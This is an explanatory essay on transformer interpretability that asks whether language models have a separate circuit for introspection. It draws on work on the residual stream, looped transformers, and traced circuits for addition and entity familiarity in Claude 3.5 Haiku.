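# Whether a Transformer Has a Separate Part That Watches Its Own Thinking

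## How a transformer runs, and what would count as a separate introspection module

A language model is a program that continues text, and most of the models behind today's chat assistants share a design called the transformer. Suppose a user asks such a model for 36 + 59, gets the right answer, 95, and then asks how the model did it. The model writes that it added the six and the nine, carried the one and added up the tens. School textbooks give the same explanation, so the model might have written it regardless of how its layers computed the answer, even though it reads like a report from someone who watched the calculation.

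Researchers want to know whether a transformer has a part that represents what the rest of the network is doing and shapes what the model writes about itself. In each case, they have to find out whether such a part exists, what input it receives, and whether the model's self-report changes when they disable it. These questions are about function. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, explicitly leaves subjective experience aside, as does most work in this area.

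### From prompt to answer

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) lists the parts that then process the tokens. An embedding turns each token into a vector, a long row of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020). Each layer consists of an attention part followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The program uses these scores to pick the next token.

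The vector at each token position has a name, the residual stream. Attention and the MLP both read from it, compute something and add the result back in:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

After any layer, the residual stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers so far have added. The stream does no processing itself, and Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel. In large models it has tens of thousands of dimensions, so one layer can write information to one part of that space for a much later layer to read. The information stays there unless a layer in between deletes it.

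Attention moves information between positions. Each attention part has several heads that work in parallel. A head computes three smaller vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted mix of values to the current stream. The MLP transforms the information at each position separately. In the sum example, attention has to bring information about 36 and 59 to the position where the answer is due before the layers above can combine them.

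A forward pass is one run through all the layers, and it ends in a prediction of the next token. The model processes the positions of a prompt in parallel, but it writes its reply one token at a time, and each new token joins the input for the next pass. To avoid repeating work, the program keeps a KV cache, which stores the keys and values that every layer computed for earlier tokens.

By the time the user asks how the model arrived at 95, the calculation is over. Only the text of the conversation and the keys and values that the layers stored in the cache remain. Anyone who can see the conversation could write an explanation from the text. An explanation that drew on the cache could contain more, within limits that depend on which layer reads the cache.

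### Looking inside

Training fixes a model's weights. Its activations are the numbers it computes while it runs, and researchers inspect them to compare a self-report with the facts. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in the activations that stand for something recognisable. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used a transcoder, which replaces the MLPs with units that are rarely active and easier to label. The transcoder had 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together perform one function. For example, when the model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activate features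 for Texas, which promote the answer "Austin".

Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it. They remove its contribution or reset it to a reference value, then check what the model can no longer do. Lindsey and colleagues used a stronger version, pushing the Dallas features to negative values, and the model then named other state capitals. A related method, activation patching, copies activations from one run of the model into another. Such interventions are stronger evidence than the diagrams that suggest them, because a transcoder only approximates the model it replaces. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

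The logit lens reads an intermediate layer as if it were the last one, by applying the unembedding matrix to the layer's output and listing the tokens that score highest. In the early layers the list is mostly noise. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* attributes this to the method's assumption that all layers use the same coordinates.

### Four meanings of "separate module"

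People who ask whether a model has a separate introspection module can have quite different things in mind.

- (a) A designed part: weights that the engineers set aside for monitoring when they drew up the architecture.
- (b) A learned circuit: something that training produced inside the ordinary layers, and that researchers can locate and disable while the model goes on doing its main task.
- (c) Shared machinery: ordinary components that do the model's normal work and also supply its self-reports.
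- (d) An outside reader: a second system that takes the model's activations as input and describes them.

The standard transformer has no separate part designed to monitor its own processing. It consists of an embedding, a series of layers that each contain attention and an MLP, and an unembedding. The absence of a monitor is an inference from the list of components in Elhage and colleagues, who were not looking for one, but it is hard to see where one would fit. An engineer could add one.

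Some classifiers outside a model can read its activations very well. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the open model OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and added a vector to the residual stream at the words of one of them. They asked the model which sentence had changed, and they trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to answer the same question from the model's activations. Early in pretraining, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe picked the right sentence in 98.3% of trials and the model did so in 11.1%, the rate expected from guessing. For the finished base model, the figures were 99.1% and 89.6%. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the probe reached 37.2%, well above the 11.3% it scored on shuffled labels.

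So a change to the activations leaves a trace that spreads through the network whether or not any part of it uses that trace. An accurate probe is evidence that the information is present, but not that a monitor exists. Rubin and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the model relies on the features the probe found, even where the probe and the model agree. The model's own score also dropped from 89.6% to 37.7% when they added the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

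This leaves two possibilities, the learned circuit and the shared machinery. Every layer of a transformer reads the model's internal states, so reading them is not enough to make something a learned monitor. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) give the example of sentiment analysis. A model that labels a film review as negative gets the label from its own activations, but nobody calls that introspection. They require second-order computation, meaning states that represent something about other states, such as the fact that an answer was a guess. They compare this to reflection in programming languages. All programs use the values in memory, but a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

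Philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another, so Singh and colleagues instead look for a practical sign, which is whether the introspective mechanism can be separated from the mechanism it monitors. For the sum, some ablation would leave the model adding correctly but make its account of how it adds incorrect. They do not include separability in the definition, because some theories of introspection do not require it.

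*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent candidate for a learned circuit. The researchers gave models prompts containing ten labelled tokens and, in some runs, added a concept vector at one of them. The model had to output the label of the altered token, or "none" if nothing had been changed. In three open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, they found two groups of attention heads involved in this task. A set of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers, about 3% to 4% of all heads, influences whether the model reports a change. One or two "router heads" in a later layer help select the position. When Zou and colleagues reset the gate heads to their values from an unaltered run, the models reported positions less often, even though the router heads still supplied the location.

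This is good evidence that the report depends on these heads, but weaker evidence that they form a separate module. The researchers fixed the size of the set at 32 and let an optimiser choose the heads by their effect on the answer, so the group's boundary partly reflects the researchers' choices. The experiment's only task was reporting, so the patches don't show whether the same heads also do unrelated work at other times. If they do, they count as shared machinery.

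Being separate also doesn't make a mechanism an introspection module. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the mechanism that distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar names appears to be separate from the mechanisms that recall facts about the named person or thing. Lindsey interprets this as the model using a distinct circuit to answer a question about its own knowledge, without introspecting on its activations.

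The main evidence for shared machinery is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a small set of representations in Claude models that serve both verbal report and silent reasoning. When these are suppressed, a model still writes fluently but struggles with the more complex kinds of internal reasoning. The set fails the test of separability because ablating it to remove the reports also damages the thinking.

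A transformer might use a separate introspection module for some kinds of self-report and not for others. Lindsey considers the possibility that one general monitor holds a global picture of the model's "thoughts" and can answer any question about them, but he says his experiments provide no evidence for it. The explanation he finds most prosaic is that the model has several narrow circuits, each suited to one introspective task, and that some of them use mechanisms unrelated to introspection.

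### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness concerns a model's reports, whereas the four meanings above concern parts of a system. Under his definition, which has rivals, a model shows introspective awareness when it describes some aspect of its internal state and the description meets four conditions. This leaves the mechanism largely open.

The first condition is accuracy, meaning the description must be true. A model fails this condition if it claims knowledge it lacks, or if it describes the textbook method for adding 36 and 59 when its layers reached 95 another way.

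A model's description of its state is grounded only if it depends causally on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is correct, but the description is not grounded, because the model learned the phrase in training and would write it without inspecting its architecture. Lindsey tests for grounding by concept injection. He adds a vector that represents a known concept to the residual stream, then asks the model about its state.

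Internality requires the state to influence the report inside the model, without passing through text the model has already written. Suppose researchers steer a model towards a topic, and after a few sentences it remarks on its obsession. It could have worked that out by reading its own output, as any other reader could.

Lindsey explains the last criterion, metacognitive representation, with a thought experiment. Researchers ask a model what it is thinking about while they stimulate neurons that push it towards the word "love". The question leads the model to begin with "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes it add "love". The sentence is accurate, it depends on the stimulated state, and the influence was internal. But the model may not have registered a thought about love before it produced the word. Lindsey requires that the model represent the fact about its own state before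 or during the report, rather than just translate an impulse directly into language.

He says that he does not demonstrate such representations and that his evidence for them is indirect, coming from how he words the questions. When the model is asked whether it notices an unexpected thought, a push towards "love" does not by itself favour the answer "yes". He argues that a model that says yes after an injection and no otherwise must have represented in some form that something was off, even if only that the thought was unusual in its context.

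Singh and colleagues argue that a model could reliably report a change in its internal state without representing that state as its own. They imagine a rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an activation vector passes a threshold. Such a rule could be highly reliable, and its output would depend on the internal state in the right way. Zou and colleagues are more permissive and count detecting a change that arose internally as introspective access, provided that the report is grounded, is internal and does not directly translate the change into an answer.

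The disagreement is partly about words, but some of it can be tested once someone finds a candidate monitoring component. Singh and colleagues suggest checking whether such a feature responds to different kinds of abnormal processing, and whether other processes use it, for example to hedge an uncertain answer. Researchers can also check whether the feature detects tampering or only large activations, by testing it on large activations that nobody tampered with and on tampering that leaves the size unchanged.

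## What one forward pass allows a model to read of itself

There is an argument that would settle the question without any experiments. A transformer has no loops inside a forward pass, so it can seem obvious that no part of it could watch the rest. The steps are:

1. Within a forward pass, information flows only forward, from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones.
2. Monitoring requires a process that looks back at another process.
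3. Therefore nothing in a forward pass can monitor that pass.

Premise 1 is true of the standard transformer, but "looks back" in premise 2 is ambiguous. It can mean sending a signal back to a process, as a thermostat does when it switches off the boiler, or examining what the process has produced, as an inspector does at the end of an assembly line. Monitoring requires only examination. A later layer can examine the results of earlier layers by reading them from the residual stream, without any path leading back to those layers.

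The objection is partly right about control. If layer 50 detects an error in what layer 20 wrote, it cannot make layer 20 run again. It can only affect the layers above it, at the same token or at later ones, so any repair has to happen there or in text the model writes afterward.

A model needs no unusual machinery for this kind of reading. Lindsey told VentureBeat, a technology news site, that for every result in his paper he knows "some boring linear algebra mechanism" that would let the model do it. He also cites experiments by Ji-An and colleagues, in which models learned from labelled examples in the prompt to report how far their activations pointed along a direction the researchers had chosen. This is some evidence that models can read their own activations, although if the direction tracks something like sentiment, a model might also estimate the value from the meaning of the sentence.

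A later layer, though, can read only what earlier layers wrote to the residual stream. For 36 + 59, it could read a partial sum, but not the attention weights that brought the two numbers together or the values inside an MLP before its output, because neither is written to the stream. A model could therefore have a good record of its results but a poor record of how it computed them.

### The reading rule

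Let x(l, s) stand for the residual stream at position s as it enters layer l. The rule for attention is then:

at layer l, position t reads x(l, s) for every position s up to and including t

Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues (2026) describe the same rule for stored keys and values in *The Recurrent Transformer*. A standard transformer computes layer l's key and value at position t from the output of layer l − 1 at that position. After attention adds its output to the residual stream, layer l's MLP reads the stream only at position t.

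Each layer directly reads the stream only at its own depth, so layer 40 reads x(40, s) and not x(20, s). But x(40, s) still contains whatever layer 20 wrote at position s, unless a layer in between removed it. A state written at layer m and position s can therefore reach the layers above m, at position s and at later positions. The only other part of the pass that can read it is layer m's own MLP, if that layer's attention wrote the state.

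Gemma 3 27B, the open Google model in which researchers found a detection circuit after layer 37, has 62 layers, numbered 0 to 61. Suppose layer 37 writes some state into the stream at position 5 while the model generates a reply. The table shows which cells can read that state.

| Layers | Position 4 | Position 5 | Position 6 | Position 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 to 61 | no | yes | yes | yes |
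| 37 | no | writes the state | only through sampled tokens | only through sampled tokens |
| 0 to 36 | no | no, they have already run | only through sampled tokens | only through sampled tokens |

The model has 24 layers, from 38 to 61, in which to register the state, judge it and shape the answer. In general, a state written at layer m leaves 61 − m layers for this, so a state written at layer 60 leaves one and a state written at layer 61 leaves none.

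Adding positions does not increase the number of layers information can pass through. Each layer moves information between positions, but other positions can use the result only from the next layer up. If a state is to influence the prediction ten positions later, there are about 92.6 million ways to divide those ten steps among the model's 24 layers, but no route passes through more than 24 layers. Oncescu and colleagues call the standard transformer "structurally shallow" for this reason. Formal results on what a fixed number of layers can compute start from the same limit.

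### What stays out of reach

The output of layer 61 goes straight to the unembedding, and no layer computes keys or values from it. The cache therefore never contains the finished prediction with its probabilities. Suppose a user asks whether the model's last word was a likely or unlikely choice. At the new position, layer 61 can read an almost finished version of the old prediction, but only its own MLP can then process it. Layer 50 has 11 layers above it to process what it reads, but it reads an earlier version of the prediction, before the last 12 layers have worked on it.

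Early layers at a later token can read even less. Layer 5 at position 6 reads what layers 0 to 4 wrote at position 5. What later layers computed at position 5 can reach it only by influencing the choice of token, and a token carries very little information. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes models with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers. One token carries at most 15.6 bits. When the next token comes from the user's prompt, the model did not choose it, so it carries nothing from those later layers.

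The order of the conversation also matters. The columns that computed 95 ran before the user asked how the model did it, so they stored information useful for adding and for continuing the text. A later layer can read what they stored but cannot retrieve anything else from them. If the user says beforehand that the question is coming, the layers computing the sum can in principle also store information that helps answer the question.

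The same rule applies to a monitor. If a circuit in layers 40 to 45 registers that an answer is shaky, its output joins the stream, where only a layer above 45 can check it. A second monitor could check the first, but each new monitor has to sit higher in the stack, so the series ends by layer 61 and the last monitor goes unchecked. Any system that finishes in a fixed number of steps has this limit, because no later step can check the last one.

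### Two meanings of "single forward pass"

Researchers often say that a model must introspect within a single forward pass. A forward pass can mean either one column, in which one token goes up through all the layers, or the processing of a whole prompt, in which all the columns run side by side. In the table above, layer 38 at position 7 reads a state from position 5. This read happens within one pass if both positions belong to a prompt, but it crosses from one pass to another through the KV cache if the model is generating text.

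The blogger nostalgebraist explains in *information flow in transformers* that running the columns one after another and running them in parallel are the same computation, scheduled differently. The reading rule makes the parallel schedule possible. If early layers could use the late-layer states of earlier tokens, each column would have to wait for the previous one to finish, and developers could no longer train the model on all the positions of a text at once. The rule seems wasteful during generation, when those states are already in memory.

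So it makes little sense to count a cached read as introspection in one schedule and rule it out in the other. Lindsey's internality criterion draws a better line, at text the model has already written. A state meets the criterion if it reaches the report through the cache, rather than only through sampled words. Lindsey told VentureBeat that his experiments were "on hard mode", partly because all the introspection had to happen in a single forward pass. How hard that is depends on which meaning of "single forward pass" applies, because a lone column can use only its own stream, while a column at the end of a long prompt can also read thousands of others.

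Ackerman, who uses games to test language models for introspection, at first required in his definition of introspection that the model produce no output, because once a model has written something, it is hard to tell what it knows directly from what it has inferred from its own words. A reader objected that very little thinking fits into one pass, and that a measurement problem shouldn't decide what counts as introspection. Ackerman agreed that he had turned a technical difficulty into a definition without a principled justification. He now leans towards dropping the requirement and testing models both with and without written thinking.

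### Sharing layers with the task

A monitor inside the ordinary layers has to share them with the work it monitors. According to nostalgebraist, everything a transformer does is subject to a trade-off. The later a layer reads a state, the more processing that state has had, but the fewer layers remain to use it.

In the 62-layer model, a monitor at layer 12 can read only what layers 0 to 11 have produced, and has 49 layers above it. A monitor at layer 50 can read the work of 50 layers, but has only 11 above it. The better position depends on what the monitor is for. An odd concept in the input may be detectable early, but a monitor can't detect that an answer is a guess until the stream contains candidate answers. If those settle at layer 45, the remaining 16 layers have to compare them, determine whether the output expresses doubt, and still produce a grammatical next word.

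Monitoring also uses some of the model's width, which is limited because the stream has a fixed number of dimensions and each layer has a fixed number of attention heads. It need not use much, since the gate heads that Zou and colleagues found are a small fraction of all the heads in their models. Still, training will tend to keep such a circuit only if it improves the model's predictions or rewards more than another use of the same heads would. Reporting a signal that the task already needs, such as how strongly the best answer beats the runner-up, takes almost no extra capacity. This favours shared machinery over a separate circuit, at least where a suitable signal already exists.

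When someone argued that transformers cannot introspect because they are purely feedforward, Ackerman replied that he had expected the same when he began his research. In one of his games, the model is given a question and can either answer it, gaining or losing a point, or pass. It indicates its choice with an arbitrary token, so it can't rely on stock phrases about uncertainty. A model with access to its own uncertainty should pass more often on the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman describes the evidence so far, from his own work and other people's, as very modest and inconsistent, but it was positive enough to make him ask what mechanism could produce it.

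Ackerman considers several mechanisms, all of which fit the reading rule. Post-training may have models evaluate their own outputs, which could lead the late-middle layers to represent confidence, perhaps based on the size or sparsity of the residual stream vectors. The last layers could then learn to use that representation to decide whether to answer or admit ignorance. The same training might also move the choice of a response to earlier layers, leaving the final layers more room to work with it. This could explain why some models can predict features of their own answers. Ackerman also thinks attention may learn to pick up signals about the model from earlier in the context.

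He offers these as conjectures, and they have different implications for whether the model has a separate module. If the last layers merely pass on a confidence signal that the model already uses to choose its words, the report comes from shared machinery. A mapping that serves only the decision to admit ignorance would be a better candidate for a learned circuit, because researchers could disable it without changing the answers. Singh and colleagues' objection to threshold rules would also apply to a confidence signal based on vector size alone.

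### Transformers with loops

The reading rule is a design choice, and some recent models change it. In the Recurrent Transformer of Oncescu and colleagues, each layer uses its own output, instead of its input, to compute the keys and values that later positions read. Layer 37 at position 6 can then read what layer 37 wrote at position 5, layer 37 at position 7 can read the result of that, and so on. This removes the limit of 24 further layers, because each new token can add another step at the same layer. Layer 5 at position 6 still cannot read layer 37 at position 5. The older Feedback Transformer (2020) removes that restriction as well, by giving all layers a shared memory computed from the output of the whole model.

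Training becomes harder because keys and values are now available only one position at a time. Oncescu and colleagues reorganise the calculation to make training practical. At 300 million parameters, their 6-layer model reached a slightly lower prediction error than an ordinary transformer with 24 layers (2.86 against 2.892). They tested how well the model predicts text and did not look at self-reports.

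Looped transformers, also called recurrent-depth transformers, add depth within a single column by running the same layers several times before producing a token. According to *LoopCD* (2026), a model with p layers before the loop, k inside it and l after it stores p + k + l layers but computes p + kd + l when the loop runs d times. Huginn, an open model with two layers before the loop, four inside and two after, stores 8 layers and computes 132 when it loops 32 times. *RecurTrace* (2026) adds a loop to existing Qwen3 models by repeating three of their middle layers, with a memory that carries information from one repetition to the next.

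The Ouro models of Zhu and colleagues loop the entire stack. The larger one runs its 48 layers four times, for 192 layers of computation. Layer 5 in the second loop can read what layer 37 wrote in the first, which is impossible in a standard transformer. In the unrolled computation, however, each layer can still read only what earlier layers wrote. A state written at layer 37 is followed by 154 more layers if it is written in the first loop, and by 10 if it is written in the last.

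Ouro also contains a part that engineers added to read the model's state. After each loop, an exit gate with its own weights takes the final-layer vector and computes the probability that the model should stop there. In a second stage of training, Zhu and colleagues froze the language model and trained only the gate. The training signal favoured another loop if the latest one had reduced the prediction error by more than 0.005. The gate thus estimates something about the processing itself, whether the loops are still improving the prediction, so it is a designed monitor in a modest sense. But it sits beside the unembedding and writes nothing back into the stream. It can determine which loop's prediction the program uses, but the layers composing a reply have no access to its estimate, even when a user asks the model how hard it found a question.

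Consciousness researchers raise a related objection. Several theories, including global workspace theory, give an important role to activity that loops through the brain, and a standard forward pass has no built-in loops. *Verbalizable Representations* answers that each layer can act as one turn of a loop, so a feedforward network can imitate recurrence for as many turns as it has layers. The paper leaves open whether depth is similar enough to the brain's recurrence to support the same functions.

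Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, studied the functional part of that question and made no claim about consciousness. They compared two looped models, Ouro and Huginn, and a standard 64-layer model, Qwen3.6-27B. They ran Huginn with 16 loops, which gave it 68 layers of computation. In both looped models, they found representations that the model could put into words and that influenced its answers.

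Their results also show that a later loop may not have an accurate record of an earlier one to read. In one experiment, they replaced a concept that Ouro was using on the way to an answer and checked whether the answer changed to match. It did in 38% of trials when they held the replacement in place through loops 2, 3 and 4, and in 21% when they made it in loop 2 alone. In the failed trials, the new answer had risen to a median rank of 7 among all tokens by the end of loop 2, but had fallen to 44 by the end of loop 4, when the original answer was back in first place. The later loops had partly rebuilt the original content from the context. A monitor reading this content in loop 4 would find the rebuilt version and little sign of what loop 2 had contained.

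Huginn feeds an encoding of the input back in at every loop. When Wang and Reid stopped this halfway through, the model's intermediate answer dropped from a median rank of 11 to 2,749 within one loop and soon reached chance level. So the model had kept recomputing the answer that seemed to persist through all 16 loops. In both models, looping provides more layers that could act as a monitor, but the earlier states those layers would have to read don't reliably last.

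Wang and Reid also injected concepts that the models were not already processing and tested whether the models could report them. Ouro gave the injected concept as its top choice in 31% of cases. Huginn failed with all 97 concepts, none of which reached its top 100 tokens at any injection strength. The standard Qwen model also failed, and its best rank for an injected concept was 173. But when the researchers swapped out a concept Huginn was already about to express, the replacement appeared among its top five tokens in 124 of 126 trials.

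Looping alone therefore does not explain Ouro's success. Wang and Reid point to its training, which, unlike Huginn's, explicitly required a usable prediction at the end of every loop. That is plausible, but they tested only one model of each kind, and the three also differ in size and training data. Ouro also has far more layers of computation than the other two (192, against 68 and 64), so depth could be part of the explanation. The score counts only whether the model names the concept, and a direct push towards the word might achieve that without a monitor.

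## Addition and familiar names: two circuits traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In a March 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model computed 36 + 59 = 95 and compared that computation with the model's explanation. They also traced a circuit that helps determine whether the model answers a question about a named person or replies that it doesn't know. Both cases involve one small model, released in October 2024, and depend on a method that misses some of the model's computation, which affects what the results can show.

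### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps by which a model arrived at one particular token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to build one. They run the prompt through a copy of the model in which transcoder features stand in for the MLPs. The features don't reproduce the MLPs exactly: for Claude 3.5 Haiku the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. The researchers add the missing amount back as "error nodes", so that on this prompt the copy gives exactly the same output as the model. They also freeze the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The direct effect of one feature on a later one is then a simple product:

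effect of feature s on feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

A feature's total input is the sum of such effects, so researchers can work backwards from the output token and calculate how much each earlier feature contributed. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so they prune the graph, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. They then group similar features and label them by hand.

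Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information a head moved, but not why the head attended to that position. Asked in a multiple-choice question what year the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this choice to a feature that marks text following "(B)", but that doesn't explain how the model picked out 1945 as the right answer. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to cover attention patterns.

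Graphs also leave out inactive features, although a model may give an answer because one feature has switched another off. Error nodes have no inputs, so tracing backward stops when it reaches one. A graph backed by interventions in the real model is decent evidence that a path exists, but much weaker evidence that there is no monitor, because a monitor could work through attention or be hidden in the error nodes.

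Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a library that lets other researchers use the method to build graphs for open models. Neuronpedia, the website that hosts the viewer, has since published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic and four other organisations.

### How the model adds 36 and 59

When the prompt is "calc: 36+59=", the important features are active at the equals sign, just before the model writes its answer. They form two main parallel paths.

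| Stage | Size of the answer | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the numbers | "add something near 57" | "add something ending in 9" |
| Combining them | "something near 36 plus something near 60" | "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" |
| Result | "the sum is near 92" | "the sum ends in 5" |

Later features combine the estimate, 92, with the last digit, 5, to produce 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. The estimate can be rough because anything between 90 and 100 would lead to the same answer once the last digit is fixed. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a path of medium precision that works alongside the rough one.

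The middle row of the table follows from the way features work. A feature becomes active when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. Suppose that a single feature had to recognise every sum equal to 5 directly from the two numbers. It would have to respond to 1 + 4 and to 2 + 3. Writing f for the feature's input before the threshold:

f(1 + 4) + f(2 + 3) = f(1 + 3) + f(2 + 4)

The two sides are equal because they contain the same four numbers. If both terms on the left are above the threshold, at least one term on the right must be too, and the feature wrongly responds to a sum of 4 or 6. The model therefore needs an intermediate step that detects particular combinations, such as a 6 and a 9. It has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people do.

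Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by setting groups of features to the negative of their original values. When they did this to the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened, the estimate near 92 stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98, which has the right last digit for 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 expected by the same logic, so the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. Suppressing the size features did not affect the last-digit path. These results support the separation between the two paths more strongly than the details of either path.

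### The explanation the model gives

The model's schoolbook explanation partly matches the graph. The model does combine a 6 and a 9 to get a final 5, but the carrying it describes doesn't match. In the school method, the tens digit depends on a carry from the ones. When researchers suppressed the model's last-digit path, its estimate of the sum's size largely survived, so that estimate can't have depended much on a carry. The graph is incomplete, and some minor carrying mechanism may be missing from it, but the explanation presents carrying as the method and so fails Lindsey's criterion of accuracy.

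To be grounded, the explanation would also have to depend on the computation it describes, but the traced computation has no carrying step for it to depend on. Lindsey and colleagues checked whether the model had switched methods in the conversation by tracing the 95 there, and they found the same features as in the bare sum. Their graph covers the answer but not the words of the explanation, so it can't show what produced those words. A more direct test would be to disturb one of the paths during the calculation and see whether the explanation changes.

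Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and it learned to add because training adjusted its weights until it gave correct answers. This process doesn't require the explanation to match the method. The two can also differ when a model writes out its reasoning before answering.

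The reading rule does not explain the failure, since it allows later layers to read results such as "the sum is near 92". The model can reuse partial results in further arithmetic. When it completes "(4 + 5) * 3" with 27, the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9 but also feed other features that use 9 as a step towards 27.

The model also uses these features outside arithmetic exercises. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is active when the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, because 1959 plus 36 is 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding two 9s, the predicted year became 1998. These features represent numbers and their combinations, but none that the researchers describe represents the method, such as estimating the sum's size and finding its last digit separately. An accurate self-report would need some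 representation of the method.

### Why the model declines to answer

Language models sometimes hallucinate, or invent facts. Pretraining encourages this because a plausible guess is often the best way to continue a sentence. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text, the model continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked about Batkin's sport in a chat, the model apologised and wrote that it could find no definitive record of him.

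The graph for the apology contains a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to any chat between a user and an assistant directly activate this group, so the model declines by default. When a name appears, features for unfamiliar names also become active by default and strengthen the tendency to decline.

If the user asks about Michael Jordan instead, the features for Jordan activate features for known entities and known answers, which inhibit the "can't answer" features and the features for unfamiliar names. The Jordan features also promote "basketball" along another path, and the model gives that answer. The detection circuit in Gemma 3 27B likewise includes a default that other features have to switch off.

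Lindsey and colleagues tested this by activating the known-answer features in the question about Batkin. The model then named sports apparently at random, including chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes answered with words such as "Underspecified". Activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, which didn't fit the explanation. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

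The circuit can also fail. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it replied that it could not name one with confidence. In the Karpathy case, some of the known-answer features were weakly active and inhibited the "can't answer" features. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the known-answer features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The familiar name had apparently activated these features even though the model had no correct paper to give.

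### What the familiarity check reads

The Karpathy error suggests that the label "known-answer features" is misleading. These features seem to respond to a familiar name. If they monitored the search for a paper, the "can't answer" features should have stayed active when the model found none. A familiar name is usually a good sign that the model can answer, but it is weak evidence that the model knows any particular fact. A cleaner experiment would be to damage the model's memory of one fact about a famous person, leave its recognition of the name intact, and check whether the "can't answer" features become active.

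The Karpathy error also fits Lindsey's interpretation that the model judges what it knows with a circuit separate from the retrieval of facts. A person does something similar when, before any title comes to mind, she says she can name a Beatles song.

The two processes aren't completely independent, though. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, both start from the features that recognise Michael Jordan. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found that they also interact in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. The study identified features for known and unknown entities using sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but break down the residual stream itself into features. It counted a player, film, city or song as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. In the middle layers, some features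 responded almost exclusively to one group. One feature was active for the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and another for the invented "Turquoise Submarine".

Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, before any post-training, but the features also affected the chat version. Adding the direction for unknown entities made the 2-billion-parameter chat model decline nearly all of 100 questions. When the researchers altered the weights so that no component could write in this direction, the model declined far less often. Post-training seems to have repurposed an existing detector of familiar names.

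Certain attention heads in later layers retrieve facts from the position of the name. When Ferrando and colleagues added the direction for unknown entities, these heads attended less to the name, even when it belonged to a known entity. The check therefore influences retrieval, which is control. Monitoring would require the progress of retrieval to influence the check.

Within a single pass, a layer can read only what earlier layers have written, which limits how far the check for known names could monitor recall. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the difference between known and unknown names is already clear around layer 9, but two of the main heads that fetch facts are in layers 18 and 20, so nothing they fetch can reach layer 9 in the same pass. The check could still reflect an earlier stage of recall, since other researchers have found that the first MLPs play an important part in processing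 names. But at this depth it can only predict whether the heads will find a fact. Researchers can locate the check and override it while the model continues to name sports, so it has some of the separability expected of a learned module. As far as these experiments show, it represents a property of the name rather than another process in the network.

Lindsey and colleagues conjecture that more advanced models will have more sophisticated circuits for judging their own knowledge, so Claude 3.5 Haiku may not be typical of later models in this respect.

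### Confidence in probabilities and in words

A model can express confidence through the probabilities it gives to tokens or in words, such as "I'm fairly sure." *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies components that adjust the token probabilities, including a group called entropy neurons, named after a measure of how spread out the probabilities are.

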